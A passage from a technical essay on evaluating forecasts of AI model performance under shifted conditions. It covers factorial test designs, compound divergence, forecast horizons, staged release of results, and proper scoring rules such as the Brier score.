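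Forecasting a cell usually takes fewer resources than running it, so an evaluator can ask for forecasts of all the cells and then choose which cells to run. A forecaster who doesn't know the choice in advance can't concentrate on those cells. A person could hardly write 1,024 careful forecasts, but could submit a rule or a program that produces them.

### How common interactions are

Whether a small fraction is safe depends on how often interactions occur. Li's *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. In a 2006 article on these data by Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, about 41% of main effects and about 11% of two-way interactions were large enough to stand out from the noise. Interactions were much more common between two factors that each had a clear effect.

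Ten axes form 45 pairs, so at an interaction rate of 11%, an evaluator should expect about five interactions. In a design with 16 cells, each would distort the estimate of a main effect or another interaction.

The figures may also be a poor guide to AI models. They come from science and engineering, and the experimenters may have chosen factors they expected to be fairly independent. Fei and colleagues, for example, found a shortfall in all 15 of their pairs, though with their large samples they could detect smaller interactions than many older experiments could. Li's data also concern outcomes, not forecast errors, and an interaction that the forecaster anticipates does not show up in the errors.

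The second finding is probably more useful because it suggests which pairs to test first. In the invented example, the domain and the tools cause the largest drops in success when changed alone, so AB is the first pair to test. The single-axis forecast errors of 0 and 2 points would not suggest this pair. When choosing pairs, an evaluator should therefore consider how much changing each axis lowers the model's success, as well as the size of the forecast error on that axis.

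### Practical limits

Each added axis doubles the number of cells. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* calls this the "fallacy of factorial design", meaning that a method can be easy to understand and clearly effective but impossible to carry out. In ecology, each extra combination may require more plots of land or more animals.

The resources an AI evaluation needs may depend mainly on the number of cells or on the number of runs. If changing a setting means changing a line in a configuration file, 1,024 cells with one run each take about the same resources as eight cells with 128 runs each, and they estimate main effects about equally well. With one run per cell, however, each cell records a single success or failure, which gives almost no information about that combination of settings. If each cell needs its own tools, permissions or human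 graders, a fractional design, which tests only some of the cells, makes more sense. Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, recommend weighing resources against the scientific aims when choosing between a complete and a reduced design.

Many axes also have more than two settings. *Emotional expression in music* varied seven features of short pieces of music, each with two to six settings, so a full design would have needed 14,400 pieces. The researchers used an algorithm to pick a smaller set in which the settings, alone and in pairs, appeared about equally often. In a test of forecasts about AI, "new domain" could mean law, medicine or chemistry, and five domains, four sets of tools and three styles of wording make 60 cells. An evaluator can keep the two-level design and draw the new-domain tasks from several domains, but then has to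 check how much the forecast errors differ between domains, because the forecaster may fail in one of them even if the average error is low.

Some combinations are impossible to test. If the new domain is spreadsheet work and the old tools cannot open files, no agent can attempt the tasks with those tools. Missing cells upset the balance that the simple averages depend on. Without AB, the evaluator in the invented example would calculate a main effect of 6.6 for the domain instead of 10.25, because fewer of the remaining new-domain cells have new tools. A regression that includes the interaction between domain and tools can correct for this, but only if the interaction is the same with old and new wording, which is nearly true in the example.

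The effect formulas also give every cell equal weight, however rarely it occurs in real use. This is reasonable for finding out what the forecaster misunderstands, but estimating the average error in deployment requires weighting each cell by how often it occurs there.

### No full factorial test of forecasts so far

No published prediction evaluation appears to have collected forecasts for every cell of a full factorial design and scored them against the results. Existing studies contain parts of such a design. Fei and colleagues tested six shifts alone and in pairs. With the unshifted condition, this covers 22 of the 64 possible cells, just enough to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction if there are no interactions among three or more shifts. However, nobody submitted forecasts. Hunter and colleagues scored forecasts, but the predictors they report change either the model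 or the method, never both.

Their experiments could still provide a small first test. They measured spillover in Qwen3.5-9B and in Nemotron, using both system prompts and fine-tuning, which gives a full two-by-two design. A researcher could show a forecaster the results for one of the four cells and ask for predictions of the other three. The cell where both the model and the method differ would show whether changing both increases the forecaster's errors by more than expected from the two single changes. Since the study is public, the researcher would have to find forecasters who had not seen it, or repeat the experiment with propensities it did not cover.

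## Increasing the shift step by step

A two-level factorial design can show which combinations of changes a forecaster misjudges, but not how far conditions can move before forecasts go wrong. To find that out, an evaluator has to increase the shift in steps.

The evaluator can move further along one axis, for example by replacing one of an agent's ten tools, then five, then all ten. This shows where forecasts of a single effect stop being accurate. The evaluator can also change more axes, starting with new tools, then adding a new domain and new wording. This tests whether the forecaster can predict how the effects combine. If one step does both, such as going from five new tools to ten in a new domain, a failed forecast at that step could be due to either change.

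### Measuring distance before seeing the results

*Shift distance* is a measure of how far the test conditions are from the initial ones, and it is fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. The simplest measure is the setting that the evaluator changes. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues moved the camera to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance from the scene, turned it by 2 to 10 degrees, and shifted the robot's starting joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5. From these settings alone, we can order the steps on one axis, but we can't tell whether a step on one axis is larger than a step on another, such as turning the camera by 10 degrees compared with moving the joints by 0.5.

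Fei and colleagues also sorted their 10,030 tasks into five levels of difficulty, but these levels can't serve as a shift distance. The team assigned the levels according to how accurate four models were on the tasks, so those models are bound to do worse at the higher levels. Explaining their failures at level 5 by a large shift would be circular, because the team put tasks in that level based on those failures.

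A decline across the levels for a fifth model would show that the same tasks are hard for different models. There is some evidence for this. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's scores on a range of tasks accounted for about half of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's scores. It also found that a model's results on some tasks in a domain gave little assurance about its results on other tasks in that domain, so a shift labelled "same domain" can still be large.

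For text tasks, an evaluator can measure the inputs themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 rubrics for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. As *Scales++* (2025) explains, a language model reads each task and rates every demand from 0 to 5. The difference between the average ratings of the initial and test tasks could serve as the distance between them. This measure would not be circular, because the ratings don't depend on how any model performed. However, the rating model may misjudge what a task requires.

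### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built a distance for new combinations of familiar parts. Their benchmark, CFQ, consists of about 239,000 questions that a program generated from a set of rules. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Who produced Inception?" The researchers call the rules *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. They keep the frequency of each atom almost the same in training and testing, and vary how much the compounds differ:

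compound divergence = 1 − sum over all compounds of (share in training)^0.1 × (share in testing)^0.9

The result is 0 if the compounds have the same shares in both sets, and 1 if the sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on the training share is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. Cutting its share from 50% to 1% lowers the first factor from 0.93 to 0.63, while removing the compound lowers it to 0.

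The same formula could compare initial evaluations with test evaluations. In a separate invented case, half of the initial tasks are legal tasks with a search tool and half are medical tasks with a spreadsheet. The test swaps the tools in the same share of each group. Each domain and each tool stays as common as before, so only the combinations change. The compound divergence is 0.18 if the test swaps the tools in 20% of tasks, 0.46 if it swaps them in half, and 1 if it swaps them in all. This calculation omits the weights that Keysers and colleagues use to avoid counting overlapping compounds twice.

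They increased the divergence in steps of 0.1 and trained three kinds of small model from scratch at each step. Accuracy on CFQ fell from 97–99% for random splits to 15–19% at the maximum divergence of about 0.7. Divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in the length of the questions and answers explained 11–22%.

Splits with similar divergence could still differ in difficulty. The three splits with maximum divergence all had values between 0.69 and 0.72. The models reached 29% to 37% accuracy on one of them, so they must have averaged below 15% on the other two. Equal increases in divergence didn't reduce accuracy equally either. In *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, a divergence of only 0.2 made errors about ten times as common as a random split did.

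More recent work challenges the link between divergence and difficulty. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, made 120 versions of SCAN, a simpler dataset of commands such as "look left twice". They added up to 90 invented verbs or up to 90 invented sentence structures to the training data and kept the test set the same. The additions increased the divergence by making the training data less like the test data, but the models became much better at handling a new verb or structure. Across 24 of these datasets, accuracy with a new verb correlated at +0.94 with compound divergence, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found a strong negative relationship.

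The two results are compatible because the researchers increased the divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues divided a fixed pool of questions so that training contained fewer of the combinations in the test. Moisio and colleagues added material that was absent from the test but taught the model a more general rule. Similarly, adding varied initial evaluations that resemble none of the test evaluations to a prediction evaluation may increase the measured distance even though the forecaster has more to learn from. An evaluator who wants to compare forecasts at different distances should therefore keep the initial evaluations fixed and change only the test evaluations.

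### The forecast horizon

Once each step has a distance, an evaluator can measure how far forecasts stay good. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring this with the *forecast horizon*, the distance at which forecast quality falls below a set threshold. Weather forecasters use the idea when they publish forecasts only for a certain number of days ahead.

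The distance can be measured in space as well as time. In one of their examples, Petchey and colleagues used the bird community at one place in North America to predict the community at another. With a threshold correlation of 0.7, the horizon was just over 600 kilometres.

They suggest setting the threshold at an arbitrary value or at the average performance of a simple statistical model. In applied work, they suggest that the people who will use the forecasts should help choose it. In a prediction evaluation, the threshold could be the point where the forecaster no longer beats a *reference forecast*, a simple mechanical forecast that requires no understanding of the model. The evaluator should fix the threshold in advance, because changing it can move the horizon a long way if quality declines slowly.

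The idea of a horizon depends on forecasts getting worse with distance, and they don't always. When Petchey and colleagues predicted whether native moths and butterflies would feed on introduced plants, the forecasts were better for plants only distantly related to the insects' known hosts. They also describe "blind spots", where forecasts are good at short and long distances but poor in between.

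Blind spots seem likely in AI evaluations too. In LIBERO-Plus, the success rate of the model WorldVLA fell from 79.1% to 0.3% when the camera changed. Someone who expects a model to fail completely under a very large shift can forecast its success rate accurately without understanding much about the model. It is harder to forecast the size of shift at which the model begins to fail, so an evaluator should publish the forecast error at every step as well as the horizon.

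### More requests of the same kind

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* increases only one condition, the number of requests. The researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From the same pool, they drew a small evaluation set and a much larger "deployment" set, then used the small set to forecast the risk from the most dangerous request in the large one.

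The method assumes that as a set of requests grows, the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of them rises in a regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The actual method fits this pattern to the ten requests in the evaluation set that are most likely to get a harmful answer.

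When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sizes they tried, including evaluation sets of only 100 requests. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In a related test, forecasts used to choose between two models for generating attacks tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. One would expect this pattern as forecasts approach a horizon, but the study doesn't determine where the horizon lies. Its deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than its evaluations, while real services handle billions of requests a day. The 86% figure also applies only to changes in scale, and users who phrase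 their requests differently would add a second kind of shift.

### From familiar tasks to new benchmarks

In other studies, each step removes more of what the forecaster could learn from. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained programs on 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests to which many researchers contributed. Each result belonged to one model family, model size, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. The team withheld results in increasingly demanding ways:

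- At the easiest step, it withheld individual results at random. The program might have to predict a score with two worked examples after seeing the same model's scores on that task with one and three.
- At the next step, it withheld a model's results on a task for every number of examples, or a whole family's results on a task for every model size.
- It then withheld everything about how a given family did on a given task.
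- At the hardest step, it withheld a whole block of tasks for a whole model family, as if a new family had taken only part of the benchmark.

The best program explained over 95% of the variation in scores at the easiest step and 86% at the hardest, so the unexplained share grew from under 5% to 14%. Results also varied more from one split to another at the harder steps. A common mistake was to predict too high a score.

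These results are mainly of historical interest because the models include GPT-3 and PaLM. Even the hardest step was fairly mild, since the program's training data covered every model family on other tasks and every task with other families. For this reason, Ye and colleagues describe their main experiments as interpolation.

Later studies go further by withholding whole benchmarks. *General Scales*, which covers 15 language models and 63 tasks, compares predictions for familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks. Predictors that used the demand ratings outperformed those that worked directly from the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This suggests that a description of what tasks demand generalises better than patterns in their wording.

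*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies a similar sequence to coding agents, with a different reference forecast for each step. For new tasks, the reference is the agent's average success rate. For a new benchmark, it is the average success rate of the agent's language model across scaffolds. For a new agent, it is each task's average success rate among other agents. Which simple forecasts are available depends on what the forecaster has seen, so beating the reference may not be equally hard at every step.

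*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives error figures at three steps for programs that predict the course of a language model's training run. At the first step, the program had learned from other runs in the same sweep as the run it was predicting. A sweep is a group of runs with systematically varied settings. The second step withheld the family of sweeps that included this one, and the third withheld every run from the same source. The table shows the results for one of the programs.

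| What the program had not seen | Mean absolute error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the run itself | 0.105 | 0.076 to 0.141 |
| The family of sweeps | 0.165 | 0.112 to 0.227 |
| The whole source | 0.188 | 0.149 to 0.230 |
| Language model without such training | 0.150 | 0.106 to 0.200 |

If the language model in the last row is the reference, the program's horizon lies between a familiar sweep and a new one. This conclusion is uncertain because the intervals overlap a great deal.

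Another program in the study had a skill of 0.79 at the first step, 0.28 at the second and 0.46 at the third, but most of the rise between the last two steps was chance. For some sources, those two steps used the same training data, and the results differed only because training the program twice gives different results. When the researchers averaged the two versions in those cases, the skill was 0.37 at the second step and 0.39 at the third. An evaluator who sees a surprising change between two steps should therefore check that the conditions differed and repeat each step before explaining the change.

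### The order in which axes change

The order in which the evaluator adds axes matters, as it does when an analyst divides an error among them. In the invented example, the change of domain or the change of tools, whichever comes later, appears to cause the failure. The table shows the forecast error after one, two and three changes, with a threshold of 5 points.

| Order of the changes (invented example) | One axis | Two axes | Three axes | Change that takes the error above 5 points |
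| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain, tools, wording | 0 | +22 | +22 | Tools |
| Domain, wording, tools | 0 | 0 | +22 | Tools |
| Tools, domain, wording | +2 | +22 | +22 | Domain |
| Tools, wording, domain | +2 | +2 | +22 | Domain |
| Wording, domain, tools | −1 | 0 | +22 | Tools |
| Wording, tools, domain | −1 | +2 | +22 | Domain |

The forecasts fail at the second change in two of the orders and at the third in the other four, so whether this forecaster can handle two simultaneous changes depends on which two come first.

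Averaging the cells doesn't solve the problem. The average absolute error is 1 point with one change, 8 points with two and 22 points with three. The 8-point average comes from errors of 22, 0 and 2 points for the three pairs of changes, so the averages make the decline in accuracy look more gradual than it is.

One remedy is to change the axes in several orders and compare where the error appears. Two opposite orders can be enough. If a single pair of axes causes the failure, the error appears when the second member of the pair changes, and reversing the order makes the other member second. In the invented example, the error appears when the tools change in the order domain, tools, wording, and when the domain changes in the order wording, tools, domain, so the pair is domain and tools. Averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does, would hide the fact that these two changes cause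 the failure only together.

With ten axes, two opposite orders need 20 cells, while the full factorial design needs 1,024. The method becomes unreliable if several pairs of axes interact, because different sets of pairs can produce the same jumps.

A more thorough remedy is to run factorial cells at each distance. Suppose the evaluator chooses a small, a medium and a large shift in both domain and tools. At each distance, the agent faces the new domain alone, the new tools alone and both together. Including the unshifted cell, this takes ten cells, whereas testing every combination of distances would take 16. The evaluator can then see at what distance the interaction begins. If the combined drop equals the sum of the separate drops for small and medium shifts but not for large ones, the invented forecaster can safely add the drops up to the medium distance.

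### Staged release

In a *staged release*, the evaluator gives the forecaster the results for each axis alone and asks for forecasts of the combinations. After the forecaster has submitted a forecast for every combination, the evaluator randomly selects which ones to run, and so can't pick those that suit a preferred conclusion.

In the invented example, the evaluator would release the true rates of 70%, 60% and 75% for a new domain, new tools and new wording. The forecaster, who still adds the drops, would now make these forecasts:

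| Withheld combination (invented example) | Forecast before the release (%) | Forecast after the release (%) | True rate (%) | Error after the release (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain and tools | 52 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Domain and wording | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Tools and wording | 57 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| All three | 47 | 45 | 25 | +20 |

The release removes the errors that came from misjudging single axes, so the remaining 20 points come entirely from the interaction between domain and tools. A staged release therefore tests whether the forecaster knows how effects combine, and it gives no credit for predicting the separate effects. If the evaluator can run only one of the four combinations and picks it at random, there is an even chance of missing the failure. With two, the chance falls to one in six.

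*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tests programs that predict how a model will respond, using a similar split. The researchers degraded two kinds of input to the model, with six levels for each, giving 36 cells. They fitted the programs on the 11 cells in which at most one input was degraded, and tested them on the 25 in which both were. They also kept all versions of an example together, so that no program was fitted on a less degraded version of a test example.

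If the evaluator uses the same tasks in the single-axis tests and the combinations, and releases the result for each task, the forecaster can see which tasks the model fails after each change. They can then count the tasks that fail under both changes instead of having to estimate the overlap. The evaluator can avoid this by releasing only the success rates. Using new tasks for the combinations would also avoid it, but those tasks might differ in difficulty from the old ones.

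Practice results can also leak information about the test. Keysers and colleagues warn against tuning a model on examples with the same distribution as the test, because the model may then generalise only in that one way. They tuned theirs on a random split instead. Similarly, a forecaster who practises on some of the combinations may learn a correction that works only for those axes.

Even the decision to continue can tell a forecaster about earlier results. If the evaluator moves to a larger shift only when the model has behaved safely so far, a forecaster who receives the next set of questions can infer that the model behaved safely at the smaller shifts.

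### Learning between steps

Releasing the results after each step changes what the later scores mean. Suppose the invented forecaster learns that the true rate with a new domain and new tools is 30%. The forecaster then subtracts 5 points for new wording and predicts 25% for all three changes, which is correct. If the evaluator had released the result for domain and wording instead, the forecast would have stayed at 45%, which is 20 points too high. The evaluator had already revealed the interaction, so the correct forecast doesn't show that the forecaster understood it from the start.

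The same is true when only one condition changes. Forecasting the risk from 90,000 requests after seeing the results for 900 is a hundredfold extrapolation. If the evaluator first releases the results for 9,000 requests, the last step is only tenfold. A forecaster could do well at each step and still be unable to predict the final results from the initial ones.

How much a forecaster gains from released results also depends on what they already know. *TokenCast* (2026) concerns programs that predict how much text an AI agent will process or produce during a task. A program whose only data came from three tasks by a new model had a normalised error of 1.22. A second program, which also had data from other models, had an error between 1.01 and 1.07 with up to 20 of the new model's tasks, and 0.98 with all of them. Additional results from the new model reduced the second program's error only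 slightly.

An evaluator can separate learning from initial understanding by collecting forecasts for every step at the start, then letting the forecaster revise the remaining ones after each release. In the invented example, the original forecast for all three changes is 47% and the final one is 25%, so the error falls from 22 points to zero. A regulator who must approve a full release in one step needs to know how accurate the original forecasts are. The revised forecasts are more relevant to a developer who plans to extend access gradually and can stop after any step.

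## Scoring forecasts made under one shift or several

To compare original forecasts with revised ones, or one forecaster with another, an evaluator needs a rule that turns forecasts and results into a score. The choice of rule matters because forecasters who know the rule may adapt to it.

The 50% expected from guessing isn't always the right standard for a developer's yes-or-no answers, though Chan would use it. In the invented example, the agent completes 30% of tasks when the domain and the tools are both new, so a developer who answers "no" to every task there is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about individual tasks. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem and also distinguishes a forecaster who expects 52% success from one who expects 95%, which yes-or-no answers can't do.

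### The Brier score

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology (Brier, 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

If the true probability of success is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is:

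p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is outcome noise, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the squared forecast error, which is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule *proper* if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

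Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the evaluator scored single tasks by the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed the chance of success was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%.

With a new domain and new tools, the invented forecaster predicts 52% and the true rate is 30%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.0484 = 0.2584. The first term is outcome noise, which makes up about four-fifths of the score and differs between cells. Even a perfect forecast would score 0.21 on average here, but 0.16 in the unshifted cell, where the true rate is 80%. It is better to compare cells using only the second term, the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, which an evaluator can estimate by running many tasks in each cell.

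Some of the p(1 − p) treated as noise may be predictable. If the agent always solves certain tasks and never solves others, a forecaster who knew which were which could reach a Brier score of zero. Subtracting p(1 − p) is suitable when forecasts are about a cell's success rate, but an evaluator who asks about individual tasks should keep the full score.

### Five references for the same forecast

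A squared error of 484 (22 × 22) means little by itself. A skill score compares it with the loss of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − forecaster's loss ÷ reference forecast's loss

The loss is the squared forecast error. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for one worse than the reference. The table gives the skill of the 52% forecast against five references.

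| Reference for new domain and new tools (invented example) | Reference forecast (%) | Error of the reference (points) | Skill of the 52% forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change from the initial rate | 80 | +50 | 0.81 |
| Worse single shift | 60 | +30 | 0.46 |
| Multiplied rates | 52.5 | +22.5 | 0.04 |
| Added losses | 50 | +20 | −0.21 |
| Added log-odds | 46.7 | +16.7 | −0.74 |

The last reference uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 4 without a shift, 2.33 with a new domain and 1.5 with new tools. Adding changes in log-odds is the same as multiplying changes in odds, so the expected odds with both shifts are 2.33 × 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.875, a success rate of 46.7%. Unlike adding losses, this method can never predict a success rate below zero.

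The same forecast can therefore look excellent or very poor depending on the reference. An evaluator who picks the reference after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict they want, so it has to be fixed in advance. In epidemiology, *Mind the Baseline* compared ten ways of building a reference for forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. Between 10% and 93% of the influenza models beat the reference, depending on which was used, and the ranking of the models also changed.

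The evaluator also has to state which loss the formula uses. With the full Brier score, the skill against "no change" would be 0.44 instead of 0.81, and even a perfect forecast of 30% would reach only 0.54.

### What it takes to show knowledge of combinations

Beating a "no change" baseline shows only that the forecaster expected the shifts to lower performance. To show knowledge of how the shifts combine, a forecaster has to beat a baseline that assumes they don't interact, such as one that adds up the loss from each shift or the change in log-odds from each.

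This comparison is slightly unfair to the invented forecaster, because every reference in the table except "no change" uses the true rates for single shifts, which the forecaster didn't have. A staged release removes the difference by giving the forecaster those rates before they forecast the combination. Alternatively, the evaluator can build the reference from the forecaster's own single-axis forecasts. That gives 70 + 62 − 80 = 52%, the same as the forecast for the combination, so the skill is zero, meaning that the forecaster added nothing to their beliefs about the separate shifts. But a forecaster could inflate their skill score in this version by deliberately giving bad single-axis forecasts, so the evaluator has to score those as well.

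A genetics study shows how informative a no-interaction reference can be. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models that predict how cells respond when researchers activate two genes at once. They trained the models on data from 100 single genes and half of 124 pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. Every model had a substantially larger error than a reference that used no data on pairs and simply added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale.

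Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then checked whether the models could at least identify the interactions. None did better than predicting "no change". The team also suspects that some earlier comparisons were too easy. In one, the linear reference seems to have predicted no change for any gene absent from its training data.

Positive skill against a no-interaction reference should still be checked, because a forecaster can get it by being pessimistic about everything. In the invented example, someone who didn't know that the domain and the tools are the pair that interacts could multiply the single-shift rates and then lower every result by 15%. Their errors for the three pairs would be about +15, −9 and −7 points, and their skill against added losses would be 0.12.

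### When the reference is exactly right

A skill score can be undefined for a single cell. With new tools and new wording, the added-losses reference gives exactly the true rate of 55%, so its error is zero and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator can avoid this by summing squared errors over several cells before dividing. Over the three pairs and the triple combination, the squared errors sum to 972 for the forecaster and 800 for the added-losses reference, which gives a skill of −0.22.

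Dividing by the reference's score can also remove the forecaster's incentive to be honest. Suppose an evaluator scores a single task with a 30% chance of success, and the reference forecast is 80%. The reference's Brier score is 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The forecaster's loss therefore counts 16 times as much after a success as after a failure, and the forecaster maximises expected skill by stating 87% instead of 30%.

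Over many tasks, the reference's average loss hardly varies, so the problem fades. This is probably why statisticians describe it differently. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines skill with expected losses and concludes that it gives forecasters the right incentives. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) makes a similar claim but limits it to large test samples. With few tasks, an evaluator can keep the right incentives by rewarding the difference between the forecaster's loss and the reference's, and publish the skill score only as a description.

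### Weighting the cells

The invented forecaster is almost exactly right in six cells and 22 points too high in the other two. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) therefore depends heavily on the weight given to those two cells.

| Weights (invented example) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 70% on the unshifted cell, the rest spread evenly | 6 |
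| Equal weights | 11 |
| 70% on the cell with everything new, the rest spread evenly | 19 |

Equal weights help find what the forecaster misunderstands, but an estimate for deployment needs weights based on expected use. The weights, like the reference, have to be fixed before the results are known, because a developer could otherwise argue for whichever row looks best.

Combining ranks instead of errors limits the influence of cells that are much harder to predict than others. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a contest with 15 categories, covering three quantities at five distances into the future. The organisers added up each forecaster's ranks across the categories, and the forecaster who came second would have come first on summed raw scores. They consider raw scores theoretically cleaner, but summing them gives more influence to the categories with the largest errors. Evaluators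 of predictions often want this, because a 22-point error matters more than a 2-point one.

### Chance and shared tasks

An evaluator has to estimate the true rate from a finite number of runs. If the true rate is 30%, the observed rate from 100 separate runs has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so even a perfect forecaster would have an expected squared error of 21 squared points. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the squared error. The estimate is r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. The corrected value can be negative in some cells. The evaluator should keep these negative values when averaging over cells, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

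Noise pulls skill scores towards zero because it adds the same amount to the forecast's loss and the baseline's loss. For new tools alone, the forecast of 62% has a true skill of 0.99 against "no change". With ten runs and no correction for noise, the expected losses would give a skill of 0.62.

Noise in the reference has a different effect, making the reference easier to beat. If the evaluator estimates the unshifted rate and the two single-shift rates from 100 runs each, the added-losses reference has a standard error of 7.8 points. This raises its expected squared error from 400 to 461, and the skill of the 52% forecast rises from −0.21 to −0.05. This is a reason to measure the single shifts precisely.

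When cells share tasks, their results can be correlated. If the evaluator happens to write unusually hard tasks for the new domain and uses them in all four new-domain cells, the forecasts for all four will look too optimistic. If four cells each have a standard error of 4.6 points, their average has a standard error of 2.3 points when the tasks are independent, but 3.6 when the results correlate at 0.5 between cells. To estimate the uncertainty correctly, the evaluator can repeatedly resample the tasks, keeping all the results for each task together, and recalculate the score each time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* similarly resamples whole groups of related training runs, because some of its runs continue or branch off from others.

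### Penalising underestimates without rewarding exaggeration

All of these scores treat a forecast that is 10 points too high the same as one that is 10 points too low. Chan points out that the two errors can have very different consequences. If a developer underestimates a dangerous capability, or overestimates how safe a model is, a regulator may allow a release that does great harm. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

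To see the size of this incentive, suppose a developer thinks that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. The honest forecast is the average, 40%. If the squared penalty is four times as large for underestimates, the developer does best to state 46%. The same penalty distorts forecasts much more when it is applied to single yes-or-no outcomes, where a developer who believes the chance of success is 30% would do best to state 63%.

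Chan suggests two remedies. The first is to judge the reasoning as well as the number, so that a forecast with vague or faulty reasons counts for less than the same forecast with good ones. This makes the score depend on the judges' opinions, and a developer can write a plausible justification for an exaggerated number. The second is to look for consistent overestimation across many prediction evaluations and penalise it. That should catch a developer who adds 15 points to every forecast, but it can also penalise honest mistakes, such as those of the invented forecaster, who overestimates success by 6 points on average because they missed an interaction.

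A regulator can also change the question to match the penalty, by asking for a level that the success rate has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If the penalty is proportional to the error, and nine times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, forecasters do best by answering honestly. Alternatively, the regulator can keep the Brier score and apply the caution when it decides whether to allow a release. It could ask for the probability that a capability exceeds a dangerous threshold. If a wrong release is nine times as harmful as a wrong delay, it should delay whenever that probability is above 10%.

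The developer still has a motive to state a low number, because a low number gets the model released. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the developer cares enough about the score, for example because a bad record makes later approvals harder to get.

### Absolute scores and relative difficulty

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked language models to forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions alone. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test that left out its name and any results. The forecasting models predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

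GPT-5 missed by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. The reference forecast, the average score in the test set, missed by 21.4 and 23.0 points, so GPT-5's skill in absolute error was about 0.31 and 0.36. The reference has an unusual advantage because nobody could know the test-set average beforehand. But it is the same for an easy benchmark and a very hard one, so a forecaster needs only a rough sense of difficulty to beat it. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students each made 20 forecasts and missed by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for the average score.

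Leaks are a serious concern with published results. When the researchers let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. They also collected 79 new results and obtained forecasts of them before outside search engines had indexed the papers. Without search, GPT-5 missed these by 15.0 points, about the same as for the earlier results, which suggests that it wasn't just remembering published scores.

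The team also tested whether the forecasts ranked two results correctly. The results in each pair shared the same paper, dataset, model, metric and prompting method, and differed only in the subset of the benchmark. GPT-5 did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, especially when the two scores were far apart. Qwen3-32B's average error was only 4 or 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but the share of pairs it ranked correctly was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

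Park and colleagues conclude that relative difficulty is easier to forecast than absolute scores. But the matched pairs resemble a single-axis split, while the absolute scores come from tests that differ in many ways. Relative difficulty may be easier to forecast partly because the pairs hold everything else constant.

Correct ordering is also a weak test of whether someone understands combinations. The invented forecaster puts all eight cells in the right order, from 80% for the unshifted cell to 47% for the cell with everything new. It would get a perfect score based on order alone, despite two errors of 22 points. Park and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-5's 100 largest forecast errors on accuracy scores. They judged that 32% of these forecasts underestimated how errors build up over several steps of reasoning.

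### Forecasts of training runs

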